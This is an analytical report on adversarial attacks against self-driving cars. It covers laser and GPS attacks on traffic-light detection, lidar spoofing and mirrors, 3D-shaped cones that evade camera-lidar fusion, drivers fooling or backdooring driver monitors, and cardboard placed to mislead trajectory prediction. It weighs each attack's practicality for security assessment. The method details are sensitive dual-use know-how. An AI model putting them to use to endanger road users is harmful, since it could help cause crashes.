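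Adversarial training looks best because it adds no processing time while the car is driving. Chen and colleagues warn that it damages accuracy at long range, where the retrained model underestimated the distance by 43.04 metres on average, but only in images with random noise. Under the three optimised attacks, its error at that range was below 1.5 metres, so a general loss of accuracy at long range does not explain the larger error well.

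The gain at close range may also be smaller than it appears. Retraining on random noise alone cut the error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 7.43 metres, although such images contain no optimised pattern to learn from. A likely reason is that the researchers had computed the test patterns for the original model, and the patterns lost their effect once retraining changed its parameters. An attacker who computed new patterns for the retrained model might well cause larger errors.

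The defences performed differently on a second task, in which a separate detector looked for stop signs. The fast gradient sign method, which was only moderately effective on distance measurement, reduced the share of signs detected to 61%. The diffusion model restored it to 94%. Training on images attacked with Robust Physical Perturbations left it at 60%, so learning to resist that attack did not help the detector resist the fast gradient sign method. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent different versions of the same image in similar ways, left it at 52% to 59%, slightly worse than no defence. Manufacturers who test a defence against one attack on one function therefore learn little about how well it works against other attacks or on other functions.

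### Traffic lights

Only the camera can detect the colour of a traffic light, so traffic lights share the main weakness of signs. A map can record where a light stands but not which colour it is showing. Errors can also have worse consequences than with signs, because a car that mistakes a red light for green may drive into crossing traffic.

Even so, the published attacks are harder to carry out than placing a sticker. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe one from 2022 that points a laser at the car's camera. Many cameras record an image row by row, so light that flashes quickly enough colours only some of the rows. The resulting stripe can cover the traffic light in the image and change the colour the model detects. The attacker has to be near the junction with the equipment and hit a small lens, although this is easier when the car is stopped at a red light.

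Shen and colleagues describe another attack, which uses false satellite positioning signals. A driving system can use its position and a map to decide where in the image to look for the traffic light, so a false position may make it look in the wrong place. In simulation, this made a system run a red light or wait at a permanent red. The attack also requires a transmitter within range of the car. A printed pattern near the light would be easier to leave behind. *AdROD* includes such patterns among the attacks a detector should withstand, but there is much less physical evidence for them than for altered signs.

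### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse. If the echo returns after time t, the distance is half the path that light covers in that time:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point at 15 metres, where there may be nothing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that the sensor can hardly recognise such an attack, because the false pulse arrives in the same way as a real echo and nobody has touched the vehicle. Stronger pulses can also drown out the real echoes, so that the lidar no longer detects an object.

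Until recently, there was good reason to think these attacks were impractical. Earlier physical tests had a range of at most 15 metres, and the targets were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, except in one test where attacker and target moved side by side. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system that finds a car's lidar, follows it and keeps the attacking laser on it (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). They attacked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away and hid an object in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance at that speed. The car takes more than five seconds to cover those 90 metres.

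Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, which prevents an attacker from placing false points precisely. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, accepting only echoes with the right interval between pulses. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to fingerprinting by using some knowledge of how the target lidar scans. At 60 km/h this version succeeded every time, but only until the car was 40 metres from the obstacle. A car that detected the obstacle from then on would still have room to stop.

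Sato and colleagues were also the first to attack a vehicle operated by driving software, the open-source system Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. They report running this test at night on a private road, at 5 km/h to avoid damage. They demonstrated the attack at high speed only in separate experiments, without a crash. The attack also assumes a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. A well-equipped specialist could carry it out, but these constraints make it unattractive to almost anyone else.

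Laser attacks also reach fewer cars. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, note that an attacker can typically target only one vehicle at a time, whereas an altered sign affects every vehicle that passes. They therefore propose comparing the victim's measurements with those of nearby vehicles as a defence. In simulation, the comparison identified each type of attack they tried. However, this defence requires cars to trust one another's data. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite an attack in which a participant in such a scheme shares false measurements to add or remove objects.

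Mirrors could make lidar much more exposed. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors redirect the sensor's laser beams, so it reports an obstacle that isn't there or misses a real one. The attacker needs no electronics or special manufacturing. The researchers measured the effect in controlled physical experiments and showed it could cause dangerous driving decisions in Autoware. On Chakraborty and Chen's scale, a mirror that is easy to place, moderately noticeable and cheap would score 0.67, compared with 0.04 for a laser attack.

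### When a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion protects a car only if the attack leaves at least one sensor unaffected and that sensor can observe the relevant property. The protection also depends on how the system resolves disagreements between sensors.

Suppose an attack fools the camera in 90% of cases and the lidar in 5%, independently of each other. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, an attack that hides an object has to fool both sensors and succeeds in 4.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.05). An attack that creates a false object has to fool just one and succeeds in 90.5% (1 − 0.1 × 0.95). If the car requires both sensors to agree, hiding an object succeeds in 90.5% of cases and creating a false one in 4.5%. No simple rule protects against both kinds of attack, so a designer who tries to stop cars from braking for projected pedestrians may make real ones easier to hide.

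Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that cameras and lidar fail independently. Paint changes the camera image but hardly affects lidar, whereas an object's shape affects both. The researchers took computer models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on the surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. They used gradients to find a shape that both the camera and lidar detection models would miss, averaging over many positions as attackers do for signs.

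The researchers tested the shapes in 100 recorded driving scenes against the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo and an older version of Autoware. The attack succeeded in more than 91% of cases. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in 8% of cases, so the attack worked because the shapes were optimised, not just because the cone was dented. Shapes designed for one combination of models fooled another in about 75% of cases.

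The physical tests were more limited. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 measurements and the altered one in 1 of 108. After losing access to the vehicle, the researchers tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road. The software missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, all of which corresponded to distances of only 3 to 3.5 metres from a real car. Finally, they placed the full-size cone in a simulator, where Apollo, driving at 30 km/h, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped before the ordinary one every time. The altered cone went undetected in both the camera and lidar data in every frame, so the fusion software had no detections to combine.

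Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the models in full. Printing a cone one metre high also takes an industrial printer. The researchers did not test the attack on a real self-driving car, on systems that include radar in the fusion, or on systems that learn how to combine sensor data. They argue that a cone the car fails to detect could do serious harm if the attacker filled it with something heavy or put nails behind it. But someone who wants to damage cars can scatter nails without a cone, so the attack adds little to what is already possible.

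The experiment matters more as evidence that an attacker can bypass fusion. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe another way to do this, a "frustum attack" that alters only the lidar data. The false points agree with something the camera really sees, so the two sensors do not appear to conflict. Fusion still makes attacks harder, often much harder, but an assessor cannot assume that two sensors will fail independently.

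### What researchers choose to attack

The number of papers about attacks on a function may not reflect how exposed it is. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences, and more than 86% of the targets were in perception. Cameras accounted for 60.0% and lidar for 21.5%. None of the papers covered prediction or planning. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers that reported an effect on a whole vehicle, three of them on drones. Thirteen attacked perception, seven attacked models that turn camera images directly into driving commands, and one attacked prediction or planning. Most of these studies were simulations.

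Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues counted successful attacks but not attempts, so their counts cannot yield a success rate. The counts therefore do not support their conclusion that object detection and tracking are the most vulnerable part of an automated vehicle. Researchers also have practical reasons to prefer image models. Public models and datasets are easy to obtain, and methods developed for ordinary photographs can be reused, as the two reviews suggest. Testing on a real automated vehicle costs about $250,000 per vehicle, according to Shen and colleagues, so only 7.4% of the work on camera object detection examined the effect on the whole system.

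The totals also depend on how Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues selected and classified attacks. They excluded attacks that disturb a sensor without targeting a learned model. They classified the white marks on the road as an attack on perception and the dirty road patches as an attack on an end-to-end model, although both mislead lane keeping. They found no attack on localisation that met their criteria, but *SLAMSpoof* describes a laser attack that moved a car's estimated position by more than a lane's width.

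The number of papers on each function gives some indirect information about exposure. Shen and colleagues attribute the lack of work on prediction and planning partly to the difficulty of reaching them, since an attacker normally has to influence perception first. But they also point out that an attacker could influence prediction simply by controlling how another vehicle moves. If there are few papers on attacking a function, it may be hard to reach or researchers may not have tried yet, and we cannot tell which from the count.

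## Why are attacks on driver monitoring often judged impractical?

Attacks on driver monitoring are often judged impractical because the system's main sensor points into the cabin rather than at the road, so a stranger cannot easily change what it records. This argument holds up well for a stranger who wants to harm a particular driver, but it is much weaker if the driver wants to fool the system.

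### From a face to a warning

The first monitors inferred drowsiness from the car's movements, without observing the driver. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, traces them back to Volvo's Driver Alert system, which used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane. Many later systems look for steering movements typical of tired drivers, using a sensor that the car already needs for stability control. They often also factor in the time of day and the length of the journey.

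These methods become less useful as the car takes over more of the driving. When lane keeping is steering, the wheel's movements reveal little about the driver. Newer systems therefore rely on a camera, typically an infrared one above the dashboard that faces the driver. An infrared lamp lights the face so that the camera also works at night. Learned models find the face in each image and estimate head position, gaze direction and how far the eyelids are open. Some systems also check the seat, the seat belt or the driver's grip on the steering wheel.

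One simple measure of how open an eye is is its visible height divided by its width. An eye that is 30 pixels wide and 10 pixels high has a ratio of 0.33, which falls towards zero as the lids close. Because the ratio also falls in every blink, the software has to measure how long it stays low. It also has to time the gaze to distinguish a normal glance at the mirror from a long look at a phone. A rule then turns the measurements into a decision, such as sounding a warning or slowing the car.

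There is no agreement on how long a driver may look away. In *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a 2022 report for the European Commission, Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues found limits as strict as 2 seconds in the research literature. Manufacturers were still trying to make their systems accurate with longer limits.

How hard the system is to fool depends partly on its warning rule. Suppose the camera takes 30 images per second and the system warns the driver after 2 seconds with the eyes off the road, or 60 images in a row. An attack would have to fool the gaze model in all 60 images to cause a false warning, but might have to fool it in only one to suppress a genuine warning, if a single image with the eyes on the road restarts the clock. A designer can remove this weakness by restarting the clock only after a longer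 look at the road. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) lists stable alerts, rather than labels that change from one image to the next, among the things a deployed monitor needs and many academic prototypes lack.

### What the monitor is for

At SAE levels 1 and 2, the monitor checks that the driver is supervising the car. Early level 2 systems required both hands on the wheel and measured the force on it. General Motors and Ford then developed systems that let the driver take both hands off, and manufacturers moved to cameras that check where the driver is looking.

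At level 3, the driver may watch a film but has to take over when prompted, for example within 10 seconds. The monitor therefore checks that the driver is in the driver's seat, awake and responsive. At level 4, the car can stop safely by itself if nobody responds, so the driver's condition matters mainly when the driver wants to take back control. At level 5, there is no driver to monitor, so an attack on driver monitoring would achieve nothing against a driverless taxi.

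EU Regulation 2019/2144 now requires distraction warnings in most new cars, vans, buses, coaches and lorries. According to Laxton and colleagues, the requirement applies to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles sold from 7 July 2026. Regulation 2023/2590 sets out the technical details. A separate regulation, 2021/1341, requires drowsiness warnings and lets manufacturers use either steering data or a camera to detect drowsiness.

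A car that meets just these requirements only warns the driver. If an attack silences the warning, the driver is no worse off than in an older car without a monitor, unless he has come to rely on it. An attack has more impact in a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel when the monitor reports that he is watching the road.

### The case for impracticality

To change what the cabin camera records, an outsider usually has to enter the car or break into its computers. Light from outside can also reach the camera through the windows, and Deans and colleagues mention difficult lighting among the conditions monitors must handle. But a strong light aimed at a moving car would be more likely to spoil the image than to make a distracted driver look attentive, and the attacker would have to keep it on the driver's face.

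As with any digital attack, someone who has broken into the computers probably has simpler ways to cause harm. Even an attacker who targets only the monitor could replace its final result with "driver attentive" instead of calculating a change to each image that makes the gaze model produce that result.

Even if an attack on driver monitoring succeeds, the car still drives as before, and harm follows only if the driver is inattentive when something on the road needs a quick reaction. Invented figures can illustrate how rarely this happens. If a driver looks away for too long once an hour, each lapse might last 3 seconds longer without a warning. If something needs a quick reaction once every 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, the chance that it falls within the extra 3 seconds of a given lapse is 3 in 36,000, or 1 in 12,000. With one lapse an hour, the two coincide about once in 12,000 hours of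 driving, which is 30 years for someone who drives 400 hours a year, and not every such case would end in a crash.

An attacker could try to arrange the coincidence by also attacking the car's perception. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated attacks on the perception of a widely used driver assistance system, together with various safety mechanisms. Preventing collisions ahead and sideways drift depended heavily on timely intervention by the driver or an automated safety mechanism. Silencing the monitor could delay the driver's intervention, but the attacker would then need two working attacks and a driver who happens to look away. In the lane-keeping example, even an attentive driver had less than a second to react, so the attack on the road surface might succeed without an attack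 on the monitor.

A driver or passenger can reach the camera's view at any time, but has simpler ways to defeat the monitor than an adversarial pattern. Adversarial examples are therefore unlikely to come from people inside the car, but the monitor is still vulnerable to the simpler methods.

### When the driver is the attacker

Drivers have already defeated monitors without any knowledge of machine learning. Deans and colleagues report evidence that drivers subverted the steering-wheel checks of early level 2 systems and drove hands-free, which was one reason manufacturers moved to cameras. A sensor that measures force on the wheel cannot detect whether a person is applying that force or whether the driver is watching the road.

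The earlier calculation assumed that the driver's lapses were accidental, but a driver who defeats the monitor usually does so in order to look away. If he spends half the journey reading messages, he will be inattentive during half of the events that need a quick reaction. With the same invented figures, this happens once every 20 hours instead of once every 12,000, so the monitor's failure is 600 times as likely to matter.

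Cameras have made this kind of misuse harder. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that camera-based monitors had improved greatly within two or three years, partly because manufacturers had much more training data. The systems reportedly handle sunglasses, facial hair and masks better, but it remains difficult to make them work for every driver. Anything that confuses a monitor by accident can also be used to confuse it deliberately. A driver gains little by hiding his face if the car responds with a warning, but he can escape monitoring if the car simply stops monitoring when it can't see his face.

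Official tests offer limited reassurance. Laxton and colleagues could not propose an approval test that covered a wide enough range of people. They recommended that authorities spot-check the basic function and that manufacturers provide evidence for a representative part of the population. Such checks can show that the system warns an ordinary distracted driver under normal conditions, but not that it withstands someone trying to fool it. Two safety rating programmes, Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, have developed protocols that encourage manufacturers to fit better monitors. Euro NCAP planned stricter protocols for January 2026.

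On the attack-potential scale, an outsider who breaks into the car to alter the camera's images might need six months (4 points), an expert's skill (6), confidential information (7), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 25 just reaches the band for very low feasibility. A driver who uses a crude trick scores 0, which means high feasibility. If he instead designs a pattern to wear near his eyes, he might need a month (1), some proficiency (3) and restricted information about the system (3). The total of 7 still means high feasibility, but only if the pattern works, and he has no reason to design one if the crude trick works.

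Lorry drivers may have more reason than private motorists to use an adversarial pattern against driver monitoring. Deans and colleagues describe monitors that companies add to heavy vehicles and that also report alerts to fleet managers. In some of these systems, people review the recorded data to check whether an alert was justified. They would easily catch a driver who hides his face from the camera, but they might not notice an adversarial pattern that looks like ordinary clothing. This assumes that someone can make a pattern that works in a moving cab.

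### Attacks on gaze and drowsiness models

Researchers have shown that the models behind driver monitoring can be fooled, though mostly by changing data rather than anything in a cabin. *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2021) describes attacks on networks that estimate gaze from an image of the face or eyes. The researchers tested whether adding small pixel changes or a visible patch to the input image could shift the estimated gaze, or even make the model report a direction they chose. A driver looking at a phone would want the model to report a gaze straight ahead. Based on the results, the paper calls for defences in future gaze models.

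*Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) examines attacks that make a model classify drowsy drivers as awake, the error that matters most for a tired driver. The attack had access to the model's outputs but not its training data, which the researchers considered realistic for a deployed system. It altered the data samples step by step for up to 30 attempts, stopping earlier if the model classified every drowsy sample as awake. The researchers also retrained the models with slightly altered copies of the drowsy samples so that the models would behave more consistently on normal and attacked data.

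Both are digital attacks. In a car, somebody would have to insert the altered data between the sensor and the model, which raises the earlier objection that an intruder with that much access can change the result directly. A driver can avoid this objection by wearing or holding something, but a pattern on a real face, like a sticker on a sign, has to keep working as the viewing angle and light change.

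The physical evidence concerns backdoors, which make a gaze model output a false direction whenever a trigger appears. *SecureGaze* (2025) presents a defence against them. The researchers tested it in digital and physical experiments against six backdoor attacks, some of which used real objects as triggers. They also adapted seven defences made for classifiers, and none was effective. One difficulty is that a defender can check a sign classifier's limited list of labels one by one for a hidden trigger, but a gaze model can output any direction. *SecureGaze* reconstructs the trigger without checking every possible output, and the researchers report that it worked consistently against all six attacks.

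Much of the argument that attacks on driver monitoring are impractical does not apply to backdoors, because the attacker never has to enter a car. If the trigger is a common object, such as a particular kind of hat, drivers will bring it into the cabin. The attack also affects every car that uses the model. A failure that matters once in 12,000 hours is negligible for one car, but a million cars driven 400 hours a year would produce more than 30,000 cases annually. Because these would occur at random, the attack might appeal to someone who wants to damage a manufacturer but not to someone targeting a particular person. The attacker would still have to get images into the manufacturer's training data, and how easy that is remains disputed.

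### 115 threats, mostly low

In 2025, researchers published a full threat analysis of driver monitoring under ISO/SAE 21434. They selected a representative design from 21 publications. It has an infrared camera, sensors in the seat and belt, a central unit that runs the learned models, and two warning devices. Modelling software then generated the list of threats by assigning standard kinds of attack to each component. These attacks include impersonating a component, tampering with data, reading private data, overloading a component so that it stops working, and gaining more access rights than intended.

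For each threat, the team combined the effects on safety, operation, cost and privacy into a severity score, with safety counting five times as much as operation and the other two counting less. They rated feasibility by how close the attacker has to get: 10 for an attack over a network, 7 from nearby, 4 with direct access to the system and 1 with physical interference. They calculated risk by multiplying severity by a value derived from feasibility.

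| Risk | Threats | Share | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 82.6% | Little impact or low feasibility |
| Medium | 16 | 13.9% | Often tampering or impersonation, aimed at communication channels and processing units |
| High | 4 | 3.5% | Critical scenarios such as gaining excess access rights or overloading the system |

The team attribute the large share of low ratings mainly to the system's design, in which components communicate with one another inside the car and hardly at all with the outside. This supports the first part of the argument for impracticality. Their two examples of high-risk threats are attacks on the computers and do not involve a deceptive image. Elsewhere, the analysis does cover false input to the learned models. In one scenario, an attacker impersonates the camera and repeatedly sends images of a sleeping driver, so that constant warnings distract the real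 driver. This attack also requires access to the electronics.

The software assigns attacks to each component, so a design with more components would have more threats. If each of the four processing units receives all six kinds of attack in the scheme, those units alone account for 24 entries. The share of low ratings is therefore not the probability that a system is safe.

The feasibility ratings also fit attacks by an outsider better than attacks by the driver. A physical attack gets the lowest rating however easy it is, as with the sticker on a sign. Physical access is a serious obstacle for a stranger, but the driver has it on every journey. The team also considers the seat sensor reliable because other objects are unlikely to press on the seat like a person. That is reasonable for a forgotten bag, but not for someone who sets out to deceive the sensor.

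Most of the proposed countermeasures, such as encryption and message authentication, protect data as it travels through the car. They can confirm that an image came from the camera, but they cannot detect whether the driver has changed what is in front of the lens.

### False alarms and handovers

An attacker could also try to make an attentive driver look distracted. False warnings are distracting, and a driver who hears them often may start to ignore them or switch the system off if he can. Monitors also give false warnings without an attacker, because harmless actions can look like dangerous ones, such as touching an ear and holding a phone to it. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* therefore treats limiting such false alarms as a basic requirement. An outsider gains little by causing them, because he faces the same obstacles as before and would probably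 just annoy the driver.

A wrong judgment matters most at level 3, where the car depends on the driver to take over. If the monitor wrongly classifies the driver as unfit, the car may request an unnecessary handover. If it wrongly classifies a sleeping driver as ready, the car does not wake him in advance, and the error shows only when he fails to respond to a takeover request. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 278 metres in the 10 seconds he might have to respond. A car that can stop safely by itself limits the harm, but a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

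A level 3 driver also has less reason to cheat the monitor, since the car already allows him to look away. He might still cheat to sleep or leave his seat. Deans and colleagues found that the EU rules and Euro NCAP's protocols are aimed at people driving conventional vehicles and were not specifically designed to assess monitors for level 3.

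## Why are attacks on behaviour prediction often judged impractical?

Behaviour prediction works from a record of how other road users have moved. To change that record, an attacker normally has to move something himself, for example by driving a car along a computed path close to the target vehicle. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, write that such attacks have "limited real-world applicability". This judgment is sound for attacks that require someone to drive, but less secure for attacks that use roadside objects, which can mislead a predictor or a planner when the attacker is not there.

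### From a track to a forecast

The tracking software gives the predictor a series of past states for each road user, usually covering no more than a few seconds. Each state contains the position and often the heading, speed and acceleration. Many predictors also use a map, since a car in a turning lane will probably turn.

A prediction model outputs a set of possible future paths, because nobody can know for certain whether an oncoming car will turn. Some models give each path a probability. Others generate many equally likely paths, so if 80 out of 100 turn left, the implied probability of a left turn is 80%. Most models forecast each road user separately but take the others' past movements into account.

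Researchers usually measure the forecast error as a distance in metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over all forecast times, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last forecast time. If a forecast is off by 0.5 metres after one second, 1.5 metres after two and 4 metres after three, the ADE is (0.5 + 1.5 + 4) / 3 = 2 metres and the FDE is 4 metres. If the model produces several paths, researchers can average the errors over all of them.

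Neither measure shows whether an error is dangerous. A forecast that puts a car 4 metres too far along its own lane has the same FDE as one that puts it 4 metres to the side, in the path of the automated vehicle.

### How researchers compute a misleading track

In the standard attack, researchers take a recorded traffic scene, choose a vehicle near the automated one and slightly alter its past positions to make the forecast as wrong as possible. They use gradients to find these changes, as in attacks on images. They can also aim for a particular error, such as a false lane change, a false acceleration or a predicted collision with the automated vehicle.

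Changes to a vehicle's recorded track have to stay within what a real vehicle can do. Even tiny shifts can exceed that limit, although a predictor may respond strongly to them. For example, a car whose position shifts 10 centimetres forward and 10 centimetres back in alternate tenths of a second would need an acceleration of about 20 m/s², roughly twice that of an emergency stop on a dry road.

Two studies from 2022, the year in which the review by Shen and colleagues found no work on prediction, dealt with this problem in different ways. Hagenus (2024), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, describes both. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues shifted the positions and then scaled the shifts down until speed, acceleration and related quantities lay within three standard deviations of the average in the data. Yulong Cao and colleagues altered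 the car's acceleration and steering instead, and calculated the positions from those. In its simplest form, the calculation repeats two steps for each time interval Δt, and then moves the car forward at the new speed and heading:

new speed = speed + acceleration × Δt

new heading = heading + speed × curvature × Δt

Curvature is 1 divided by the turning radius, so a limit of 0.2 per metre means the car's turning radius can't be less than 5 metres. With limits on acceleration and curvature, a car could follow any track the attack produces.

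Both methods altered only the attacking car's past trajectory. Suppose an attacker wants to turn left while the automated vehicle expects him to go straight on. The altered trajectory might leave his car moving too fast to make the turn. He would then have to go straight on, as the automated vehicle predicted, and the attack would fail.

### What remains under realistic limits

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) addressed this by also limiting how far the attack could change the car's future path. They attacked Trajectron++, a widely used predictor whose parameters they knew. The scenes came from a driving simulator, in which 16 people made 1,024 left turns in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. The model used 1.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 1.2 seconds, at a moment when the automated vehicle could only just stop before the junction.

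The attack could change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and had to keep the car within 0.9 metres of its original path or position, to keep it in its lane. The researchers judged realism by how far the past track moved and how much acceleration and curvature the altered track required. The table compares attacks that maximised the average displacement error (ADE), all with the same type of limit on displacement.

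| What the attack changed | ADE | Largest shift in the past track | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | None | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 0.770 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, limited by data statistics as in 2022 | 3.073 m | 0.714 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.030 m | 0.841 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path also limited | 0.250 m | 0.150 m | 0.9 m/s² |

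The attacks with the largest errors required accelerations of about five times that of gravity. The comparison somewhat understates how well the statistical limits from 2022 work, because the simulator recordings include collisions, whose extreme values widened the permitted range. Even so, most of the error disappeared when the car's motion had to be physically possible, and most of the rest disappeared when the car also had to complete its turn.

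An average displacement error (ADE) of 25 centimetres is more than double the normal error but would rarely change a driving decision. Attacks aimed at the final position had a larger effect, raising the final displacement error (FDE) from 0.283 to 0.943 metres. The share of forecasts that showed a collision with the automated vehicle rose only from 1.5% to 2.1%.

Schumann and colleagues also introduced an attack that searches for a path that runs into the automated vehicle while the predictor still forecasts the original, safe turn. About 72% of these paths led to a collision, and the forecasts stayed as close to the original turn as they had been without an attack. The researchers consider a hidden collision more dangerous than a falsely predicted one, which would only cause needless braking.

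The figure should be treated with some caution because it assumes that the automated vehicle continues along its recorded path at constant speed. A real vehicle would update its forecast and might brake, although it would have at most 1.2 seconds to react. The attacker's past tracks also differed from the originals by no more than about 7 centimetres on average, so the attacker approaches almost normally and then turns into the other car. The predictor might fail just as badly if a driver did this without any optimisation. Comparing the attack with such a driver would show how much the optimisation contributes.

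### Why such a track is hard to drive

On a road, the attacker can change the track only by driving differently. In the most realistic attack in the table, the largest shift was 15 centimetres. At 36 km/h, a driver who is a fiftieth of a second late is 20 centimetres out of place. A computer could steer more precisely. An attacker could also look for a track that tolerates small errors, but the effect would probably be weaker.

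The path an attacker must drive also depends on things the attacker doesn't control. Lou and colleagues point out that earlier attacks assumed the victim would drive at a particular speed. The forecast also depends on other road users, so a van pulling out nearby may change it. The attacker would then have to recalculate the path while driving or wait until the traffic matched the plan.

The predictor receives the victim's own estimate of where the attacker's car is. Detection errors and the tracking software's smoothing could easily hide a change of a few centimetres. Schumann and colleagues had to smooth noisy positions even though their data came from a simulator. The attacker also needs the predictor itself or a surrogate that behaves like it, and Schumann and colleagues tested only the case in which the attacker has the predictor itself.

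Even a successful attack may not last, because the vehicle keeps making new forecasts from new observations. The attacker is also in a car next to the vehicle, whose cameras can record his number plate, and he has to be involved in any collision that he hides from the vehicle if he wants to exploit it.

An attacker could also force the automated vehicle to react by braking hard in front of it or cutting in, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. An adversarial track would help only an attacker who wants the vehicle to react dangerously to driving that looks innocent, for example to damage a competitor's reputation.

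On the attack-potential scale, the driven attack might need an expert (6 points), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4). The totals here exclude elapsed time, which published versions of the scale score differently, but preparation time can only add points and lower the feasibility rating. If public information and a surrogate are enough (0), the total is 14 and feasibility is medium at best. If the attacker needs confidential information about the predictor (7), the total is 21 and feasibility is low at best. By comparison, dangerous driving scores about 1. The scale has no factor for the attacker's risk of being hurt or caught, which probably deters people more than the cost of the equipment.

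A backdoor would remove some of these difficulties, because an attacker who can alter the training data can choose a manoeuvre that is easy to drive as the trigger. Schumann and colleagues cite a 2024 study of such an attack on trajectory prediction.

### Cardboard beside a parked car

Lou and colleagues attacked the predictor through perception, so the attacker does not need to drive a vehicle. In their scenario, a car is parked at the roadside and an automated vehicle approaches in the next lane. The attacker places pieces of cardboard around the parked car. These add points to the lidar data and distort the car's apparent shape. The detector still detects a car, but gets its position wrong by up to about a metre or its heading wrong, sometimes by as much as 180 degrees. The predictor may interpret these errors as movement and forecast that the parked car will pull out. The planner then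 brakes, accelerates or changes lane to avoid it.

Cardboard in an arbitrary place rarely has this effect, because the false path has to cross the victim's. The placement also has to work at different speeds. Lou and colleagues found a way to simplify the problem when they altered the five past states one at a time. Without an attack, the forecast path of the parked car stayed 6.3 metres on average from the victim's planned path. For the predictor AgentFormer, altering the oldest state reduced this distance to 5.9 metres, and altering the latest to 3.9 metres. For Trajectron++, altering the latest state reduced it to 2.7 metres.

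Because the latest state matters most, the researchers concentrated on a single point on the road, from which the lidar's view of the parked car is the same whatever the victim's speed. They calculated which false position and heading would bring the forecast closest to the victim's path, averaged over a range of speeds. They then searched for an arrangement of objects that would make the detector report a similar position and heading.

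In 100 recorded driving scenes with digitally added objects, up to 63% of the forecasts crossed the victim's planned path. Lou and colleagues call this share the collision rate, although no vehicles actually collided. The attacker needed up to 2,000 queries to the victim's software to reach it. With a limit of 100 queries, the attack still caused sudden braking, acceleration or a lane change in more than half of the planned paths. Objects placed using Trajectron++ were less effective against AgentFormer, with at most 31% of the forecasts crossing the planned path.

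For the physical test, the researchers put two A3-sized pieces of cardboard on tripods near a parked Tesla and drove a test car with a roof-mounted lidar past them. A trial succeeded if the attack moved the test car's planned path by more than a metre on average.

| Placement of the cardboard | Conditions | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Computed | Parked car on the left, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
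| Computed | Parked car on the right, 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Computed | Parked car on the right, 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Random | Parked car on either side | 0 of 5 on each side |
| Chosen by trial and error | Parked car on the left, 5 and 10 km/h | 3 of 5 at each speed |
| Computed, then moved by 10 cm | Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Computed, then moved by 30 cm | Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 1 of 5 |
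| Computed | Test car 1 m further left or right, 5 km/h | 2 of 5 on the left, 3 of 5 on the right |

The computed placement worked in 18 of 20 trials, so the effect survives real lidar data and small differences in speed. However, the researchers recorded the data and ran the driving software on them afterwards, so the test car never braked in response to the attack. They also drove at no more than 10 km/h, a speed at which a sudden stop does little harm. A shift of one metre, about as far as a car can move within its lane, reduced the success rate to half.

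Lou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detection, tracking and prediction models and could drive past the spot beforehand with a lidar. Their test car relied on lidar alone. A radar that measures speed would show that the parked car was not moving, and a camera might reveal that it had not turned. The researchers believe they could extend the method to sensor fusion by also choosing the objects' shape and texture, but left this to future work. They also acknowledge that the effect fades once the victim passes the chosen point, so a car that brakes there may soon drive on.

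A simple defence uses the fact that a car cannot reverse its heading in an instant. The largest possible change between two measurements depends on its speed v, the time between them Δt, the steepest steering angle θ and the wheelbase L:

largest change in heading = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L

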